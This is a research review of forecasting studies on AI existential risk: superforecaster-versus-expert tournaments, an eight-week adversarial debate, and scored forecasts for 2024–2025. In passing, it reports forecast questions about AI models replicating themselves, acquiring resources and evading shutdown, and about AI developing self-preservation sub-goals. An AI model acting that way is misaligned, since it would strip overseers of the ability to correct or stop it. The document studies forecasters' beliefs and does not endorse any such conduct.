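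Familiarity probably helped too. Superforecasters beat experts overall at this task because they better predicted the views of other superforecasters, many of whom they knew from years of shared discussion. The two groups predicted experts' views about equally well. A person may predict a small community's views well only because they belong to it.

### Long-range and short-range questions

Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The proponents also expected other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were.

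Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast was less likely to embarrass them. A forecast about 2024 could be proved wrong within two years, but nobody will check a forecast about 2100 during the forecaster's career. The researchers argue that this would also explain why months of discussion changed so little, which would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed every new piece of evidence.

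The near-term forecasts are the informative part of this finding, since strong proponents of AI risk will give high long-range estimates almost by definition. A person with a generally exaggerated sense of change should have given unusual near-term forecasts as well. High long-range forecasts without unusual near-term ones fit confirmation seeking, but they also fit a sincere theory about compounding growth. If one forecaster expects some measure of AI's power to grow by 20% a year and another expects 30%, the second person's forecast is only 17% higher after two years. By 2100, 78 years after the tournament, it is about 500 times higher. Karger similarly says in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart.

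A forecaster may also expect a sudden change, such as AI systems taking over AI research, but expect no sign of it in the next two years. That forecaster would agree with the sceptics about 2024 and disagree completely about 2100, whether or not they had a motive to fool themselves.

The overestimates of other people's fears also have innocent explanations. A researcher whose friends all work on AI safety has mostly met worried experts, and will reasonably guess that other experts are worried too. This error still comes from belonging to a camp, but through a biased sample of acquaintances rather than a wish to be right. If people guess this way, the fact that worried people predicted others' estimates poorly and the fact that people with low estimates predicted them well are largely the same finding.

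Confirmation seeking, if it happened, should have affected sceptics too. Their forecasts for 2100 were just as unlikely to embarrass them, and the discussion changed their minds as little as everyone else's. But their estimates could hardly look extreme in percentage points, because a probability can't be below zero. A worried person's estimate of 30% is 27 points above the experts' median of 3%, while a sceptic's estimate of 0.03% is only about 3 points below it. As a ratio, the sceptic's estimate is more extreme, because it is a hundredth of the median and the worried person's is ten times the median.

 

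### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts, which covered AI, energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

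| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. However, all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.5, the four would carry about as much information as 1.6 independent questions. The experts' advantage may therefore come from one good judgement about AI rather than four.

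The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, then, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This brought them closer to the truth about AI and took them further from it on climate technology. Suppose that, on some common scale, AI beats a neutral forecast by 20 points and green technology falls short of it by 20. A neutral forecaster's squared error is 400 in each field. An enthusiast who adds 10 points to every forecast has a squared error of 100 on AI and 900 on green technology, which averages 500. In general,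 if the surprises are of equal size m and the lean is L, the average is

½[(m − L)² + (m + L)²] = m² + L².

The lean therefore reduces accuracy when surprises in the two directions balance. But in a tournament with three AI questions for every one on green technology, the enthusiast's average falls to 300 and beats the neutral forecaster's 400. If the proportions are reversed, the enthusiast's average rises to 700. A ranking of enthusiasts and sceptics may thus depend on which technologies the organisers asked about.

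The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so the results don't show that the same individuals leaned the same way in both fields. Specialists may expect rapid progress in the technology they know best. The superforecasters' caution may come from a habit of expecting little change, which helped Tetlock's foxes forecast politics but made these forecasters less accurate on AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, much as Tetlock's experts had lost to simple extrapolation. The median of everyone's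 forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on near-term questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who feared a catastrophe were about as accurate as those who didn't.

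This result is evidence against a strong version of the accusation that worried people are bad forecasters, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship. A score based on a few dozen questions contains a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If the true correlation were 0.3 and the reliability 0.25, the expected result would be 0.15. With 169 participants, that is roughly the smallest correlation that would count as statistically significant.

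The questions also gave the two sides little chance to prove each other wrong, because worried and unworried participants had mostly made similar near-term forecasts. Rapid AI progress surprised both groups, so it doesn't vindicate the worried participants' fears. Sceptics can't rely on the superforecasters' reputation either, because the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and were less accurate on AI.

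The superforecasters' mistakes about AI weaken one reason for their low estimates, that dangerous systems might not arrive this century. But their answers to the later survey suggest that their estimates would stay below the experts' even without that reason. If they were certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 would still be only about 1%, half of what the responding AI experts had given without that assumption.

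Another group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Because of their longer horizon, these questions may separate the worried from the unworried better than the first 38 did. They will also help test the idea of confirmation seeking, which implies that strong proponents of AI risk should have made less accurate forecasts, relative to other participants, for 2030 than for 2024.

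## Alarmed and sceptical forecasters in an eight-week debate

After the 2022 tournament, some critics suspected that the two sides had failed to agree because few participants had met the best arguments against their own view. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller, more intensive debate between 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe and 11 who thought one very unlikely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

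The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for explaining their forecasts well and cooperating with others. For the alarmed group, the researchers wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and chose AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

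Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum exchanges turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

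| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4–65% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group both before and after the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

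The sceptics may have had little to do with even the modest fall in the concerned group's risk estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six forecasters who became less worried gave this growing attention as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. The study had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so the debate's effect can't be separated from that of the news.

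### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the long run, and a deeper difference in worldview.

The evidence suggests that the two groups engaged well with each other's arguments. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of the other side's arguments closely matched what that side had written. For example, the concerned group knew that sceptics doubted theories without real-world examples and thought that killing everyone would be very hard. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

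The sceptics also did extra reading on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. If their scepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity with the case for alarm, this should have raised their estimates noticeably. The concerned group had no matching course of sceptical reading and spent less than half as much time on the project, so the debate was a weaker test of whether they had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

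Being able to summarise an argument is only a shallow kind of understanding, though. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

### How much a crux is worth

If the groups disagree because they expect different things to happen by 2030, events will soon settle part of the argument. The participants and researchers therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk. They came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe had to be if the event did not happen.

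A useful crux is an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would change a forecaster's estimate a lot if it did. In the report's example, someone who puts the risk at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

To measure how far a new estimate q has moved from an old estimate p, the researchers use a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

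D = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The value of the crux is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

An infallible answer to the main question would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% of the maximum. The most informative question for the median concerned participant was also worth about 5%. For the median sceptic, it was worth nearly 10%, but the maximum was much smaller because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove.

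The 5% figure understates the strength of the crux because the logarithmic measure gives less weight to moderate changes of mind. Resolving the crux would move this person's estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average, a fifth of the 37.5 points that an infallible answer would move it.

An alarming event can also leave a forecast unchanged. In an example that the Forecasting Research Institute published with its data, a sceptic with the alias Eve puts the risk at 3% and the chance of a wave of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15%. Her estimate of the risk would be 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

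### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

The researchers also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap within every pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows the forecasts of the median pair, Blake and Yael (both aliases).

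| Forecast | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that models have these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they have them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging the two chances on the odds scale gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

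which is only 1 point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

Blake and Yael disagree much more about what the event would mean than about whether it will happen. If Yael accepted Blake's 15% probability for the event, her estimate of the risk would fall only from 22.9% to 21.1%. A crux can close most of the gap between two people only if they disagree about the likely outcome but agree on what each outcome would imply.

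Most of the expected narrowing between the pair comes from Yael becoming less worried if models turn out not to have these abilities, rather than from both moving towards the middle. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

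### Forecasts for 2030

The two groups nevertheless expected very different things by 2030. The table gives each group's median probability for six events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% |
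| Four published cases of AI systems developing convergent sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 65% | 14% |
| US law requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |

The two groups mostly disagreed about how AI systems would behave and what governments would do. Neither group consistently predicted more capable AI than the other. Some of their widest disagreements didn't matter for the main question, because the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk at all in response to the testing law or the four published cases.

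The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. Although the concerned group feared AI more, its median forecast for a solution was half the sceptics'. Neither group thought the answer would matter much to the risk. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one, and the median concerned participant's was 20% with one and about 24% without.

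All these conditional estimates are fragile. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on most questions. When the concerned group spent about an hour on the METR question, its median probability fell from 40% to 25%. On another question, about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size, the group's median estimate of the risk fell from 37% after ten minutes to 17% after an hour.

People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates because of the policy response in spring 2023.

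### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

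At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of severe harms: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median probabilities.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
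| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The wider definition brings the two groups' forecasts closer in ratio, but only the longer period narrows the gap in percentage points. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median forecast at the end of the debate was about 170 times the sceptics'. The wider definition alone reduces the ratio to 4.6 but widens the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years as well cuts the gap to 10 points.

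These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that sceptics are cheerful and alarmists gloomy. A 30% chance of severe harm is not a cheerful forecast, and several sceptics described even their low estimates for this century as worrying. For one harm, a collapse in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, double the concerned group's. However, nobody has much evidence about the year 3023, so similar answers to a question about it may reflect little more than shared uncertainty.

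### Different starting points

Much of the remaining disagreement was over how to reason about unprecedented events. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what had happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

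Each side also thought the outcome the other expected would require many things to all happen. A sceptic might say humanity will die out only if five things all go wrong. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the risk is about 3%. A worried forecaster might say humanity will survive only if five things all go right, and the same arithmetic puts the risk at about 97%. Neither calculation is reliable, because the steps are not independent and each person has chosen which outcome to treat as the default.

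Rosenberg and colleagues inferred these differences from what participants wrote and said, without measuring them separately. Training, social incentives and personality could all contribute. The researchers noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, which might indicate conscientiousness. But superforecasters have already worked patiently through hundreds of questions, so these habits may reflect how the researchers chose the sceptics and be unrelated to their doubts about AI risk.

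### Causes and predictions in podcast arguments

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) supports the view that the camps disagree more about how the world works than about what they value. The study used language models to analyse almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. The models broke down each guest's arguments about AI into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions.

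They then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic in each pair, and looked for conflicting premises. The table covers root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. The small remainder are disagreements about definitions.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
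| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

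The topic partly explains the result, since hardly anyone would defend extinction on a podcast. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, although the sample was too small to be sure. Speakers also leave many values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements from the rest of the argument and may have missed some moral disagreements.

The study also doesn't rule out temperament or loyalty as causes. An anxious person usually argues that AI will escape control, which counts as a forecast, rather than citing her anxiety as evidence of danger. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, but their results suggest that research could narrow the disagreement, at least among listeners who haven't yet chosen a side.

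The sceptics also complain that the case for alarm needs too many steps. In the podcast data, pessimistic arguments across all AI topics contained an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. The difference is real but much too small to explain a gap between 0.12% and 20%.

### Whether one's peers change their minds

The finding most relevant to camp identity is that the two groups would listen to different people. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more when asked again in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say that their own estimates of the risk had halved.

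| Question | Value to median concerned participant | Value to median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% of maximum | 0% |
| Superforecasters become worried | 0.43% of maximum | 1.15% of maximum |

Of all the questions due by 2030, whether the alignment researchers become less worried would widen the disagreement most. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if the researchers became less worried and 32% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

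Two motives could produce such answers. People may defer to their group to keep its respect, which would be tribalism. Or they may trust its information, and reason that if careful people whose judgement they share have changed their minds, some strong evidence must have appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second motive is more likely. The form of the question also supports this explanation, because most cruxes concern a single event, whereas the opinions of well-informed peers in 2030 would reflect everything that had happened by then. Even a forecaster with no group loyalty could find those opinions more informative than any one event.

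Trust in information doesn't explain why the two groups trust different people. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs must give the same probability once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. The debaters knew one another's estimates and still disagreed, so they must have had different priors or doubted one another's reasoning. Honest differences in priors are enough to make each side consider the other less reliable.

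An experiment could separate the two motives. Researchers would give forecasters some new evidence, then a true report that members of their own camp had revised their estimates. They would randomly vary two details:

- whether the peers had seen only the same evidence or something more
- whether the participant answered anonymously or in front of the group

If participants trust their peers' information, they should shift their forecasts more when the peers knew more, and anonymity should make little difference. If they want to fit in, they should shift more in public, however much the peers knew. Repeating the experiment with reports about the rival camp would show whether people ignore outsiders who plainly have better information.

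*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* used a related method and found that a chatbot's arguments still worked when people thought it was human. A version about AI would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing each person's answers before and after the report could reduce that number.

### What 22 people can show

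The debate is good evidence that well-informed people can discuss AI risk for weeks and still disagree enormously. It also suggests that such a debate would win over at most a minority of sceptics. None of the 11 sceptics ended with a forecast above 2%. If they were a random sample of similar people, probably fewer than a quarter of such people would.

The two groups don't represent sceptical and worried people in general, because the researchers chose them for disagreeing strongly and arguing well. People with less settled views can react very differently, as the audience did in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Most of the sceptics were also superforecasters, while the concerned participants were AI specialists, so any difference between the groups could come from their training, friends, personalities or knowledge rather than from their camp.

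With 11 people on each side, a few unusual answers can change a median. To check this, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top of the concerned group's list. The sceptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of the draws, so the evidence that peers matter most is weaker for the sceptics.

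Small changes of mind are not unusual in this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the experiences of scholars who had worked with opponents on other subjects. About 34% said that someone had changed their view, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The forecasters' stubbornness is therefore poor evidence that AI is an unusually tribal subject. It also doesn't show which side is wrong, since a group that refuses to move may have been right from the start.

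## A scored survey of forecasts for 2025

The main question in the eight-week debate about AI risk stays open until 2100, so the debate could not show which side was wrong. A survey at the end of 2024 covered only 2025, so its forecasts have already been scored. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and answers, and Epoch AI analysed the results with both organisations.

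The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 people, mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% by 2040. In the survey, the term meant AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, which leaves out physical work. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run.

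These respondents were unusually worried about AI and expected it to progress unusually fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for a similar milestone, which would put its typical member among the most sceptical tenth of this sample. If belonging to the alarmed camp makes people exaggerate what AI will do, these respondents' forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

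### Five benchmarks

The table gives the best score that respondents saw when the survey opened, their median forecast for the end of 2025, and the result. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
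| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI considers the median forecasts mostly right, except on Cybench. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3%, which doubled the error on that benchmark.

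The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was close to the result because these errors offset each other. The announcement apparently raised the typical forecast by about 40 points.

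Some of the error in the Cybench forecast came from the survey's materials. The organisers gave 35% as the best score, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which added to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Respondents also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability.

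On SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark where the median forecast was clearly too high, respondents argued that companies train their models to do well on it and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. For the remaining two questions, they forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

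| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk reaches medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk reaches medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk reaches high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk reaches high | Medium | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
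| Americans naming technology | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the three risk questions that have an answer, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The biggest miss was on biological risk. GPT-5.2 appears to have met OpenAI's threshold, which a model could reach by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees, but a model could meet the threshold without devising any.

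Resolving that question also took some judgement. OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. The organisers later counted it as a yes.

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which few respondents foresaw.

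The survey measured public concern by Gallup's monthly poll, in which Americans name the country's most important problem. Respondents expected the share who name technology to more than quadruple. The few who forecast over 5% tended to expect widespread job losses and growing fears about AI safety. Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a small round number, in which case the error is weak evidence about their beliefs.

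### Which errors alarm or hype would predict

Most of these errors suggest neither hype nor alarmism. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, although commercial success is what enthusiasts are most often accused of exaggerating. Alarmists would be expected to overestimate dangerous abilities, but respondents gave only a 30% chance to the biological threshold that OpenAI's models reached. Their overestimate on SWE-bench Verified would fit either hype or alarmism, but their larger misses, on Cybench and OSWorld, were underestimates.

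Only the forecast of public concern was clearly wrong in the direction critics of the alarmed camp would expect. People who worry about AI, and whose friends do too, may overestimate how many others share the worry, as strong proponents of AI risk did in the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI's author offers a related explanation, that technologists overrate the importance of their technology.

The same mixture appeared among individuals with good overall scores. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world usefulness. "AI 2027" also predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and slightly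 too little revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

However, the respondents may still have leaned bullish even though their forecasts were too low, because even enthusiasts can underestimate a year of fast progress. A fairer test compares the forecasts of more and less bullish people who answered the same questions.

### A comparison by expected date

Epoch AI split respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups' accuracy on the five benchmarks was nearly the same.

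| Expected date | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

Scores on the survey's leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, and higher is better. Epoch AI gives no formula, but both groups' mean scores are close to zero, which suggests the score compares each person with a typical respondent. Each group's mean is lower than its median, so a few very poor forecasters probably pulled the means down. Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", kept his name off the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

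The later group had an advantage of 0.073 points (p = 0.39). If the two groups were equally accurate in the long run, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the data are compatible with anything from a 0.24-point advantage for the later group to a 0.09-point advantage for the earlier group.

If about 375 people had both a score and an expected date, and they split evenly between the two groups, the observed gap would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations. A large difference in accuracy between the groups is therefore unlikely, but a small one could easily exist in either direction.

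Similar averages can also hide different errors. Bold forecasts raised scores on Cybench but lowered them on SWE-bench Verified. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, and each did worst on a benchmark where he had expected too much progress. They also forecast public concern well, which is weak evidence against the idea that the most alarmed people project their worries onto everyone else.

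When people answered may also have affected the comparison. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 forecast before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. The announcement may have both shortened people's timelines and raised their benchmark forecasts, so the two groups being compared could differ in whether they had seen it as well as in outlook.

A more basic limitation is that the survey included hardly any real sceptics. About four-fifths of the later group still expected the milestone by 2040. If the typical answer was 2028 in the earlier group and 2036 in the later one, the groups were eight years apart. People who expect the milestone in 2068 would be 40 years from the earlier group, and if accuracy changes steadily with timelines, the difference in accuracy would be five times as large.

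Respondents had stated how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was, and Binksmith and colleagues planned to compare the accuracy of people who saw high and low risk. However, Epoch AI reports accuracy only by the date respondents expected the milestone. A worried person and an unworried one who both expect it in 2029 fall into the same group, so the null result does not directly test whether worry makes people worse forecasters.

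Even a person's expected date need not determine their benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks poorly measure progress towards machines that can replace workers. This weakens the inference, which Lifland calls naive, that the world is roughly on track for 2030 if a group with that median date forecast benchmarks accurately. People with later dates forecast the benchmarks at least as well, so the results support their dates equally.

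### How often the 80% intervals held

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain the result over many separate questions.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
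| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Combining the intervals gives 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. On benchmarks, these forecasters were much less overconfident than Tetlock's political experts. They were overconfident about AI's effects on the economy and public opinion, where they also had less good data to extrapolate from.

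These percentages are less reliable than the number of intervals suggests. All 146 intervals for SWE-bench Verified were checked against the same result, so a slightly different benchmark score could have turned many hits into misses. Only about 35–40% of respondents to each question gave an interval, and they may have been more careful than the others.

### The Metaculus tournament

An earlier set of forecasts shows a different pattern of errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023.

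For each question, Prieto checked where the true value fell in the combined forecast's probability distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, about a tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of the probability, another tenth in the next, and so on. Taken together, the results showed no evidence of bias. But the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain the difference.

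The forecasts were not especially accurate. Their average log score, which rewards placing a high probability near the true value, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Treating every value in the range as equally likely would score zero. Prieto also doubts that some of the measures are very informative about AI. For example, the computing questions included the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

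A smaller tournament in late 2019 and early 2020 is more relevant to camps, because its forecasters included both AI safety experts and top Metaculus users. Their forecasts on 34 resolved questions showed no overall lean towards fast or slow progress. Prieto does not score the safety experts separately, so the two groups' errors may have offset each other.

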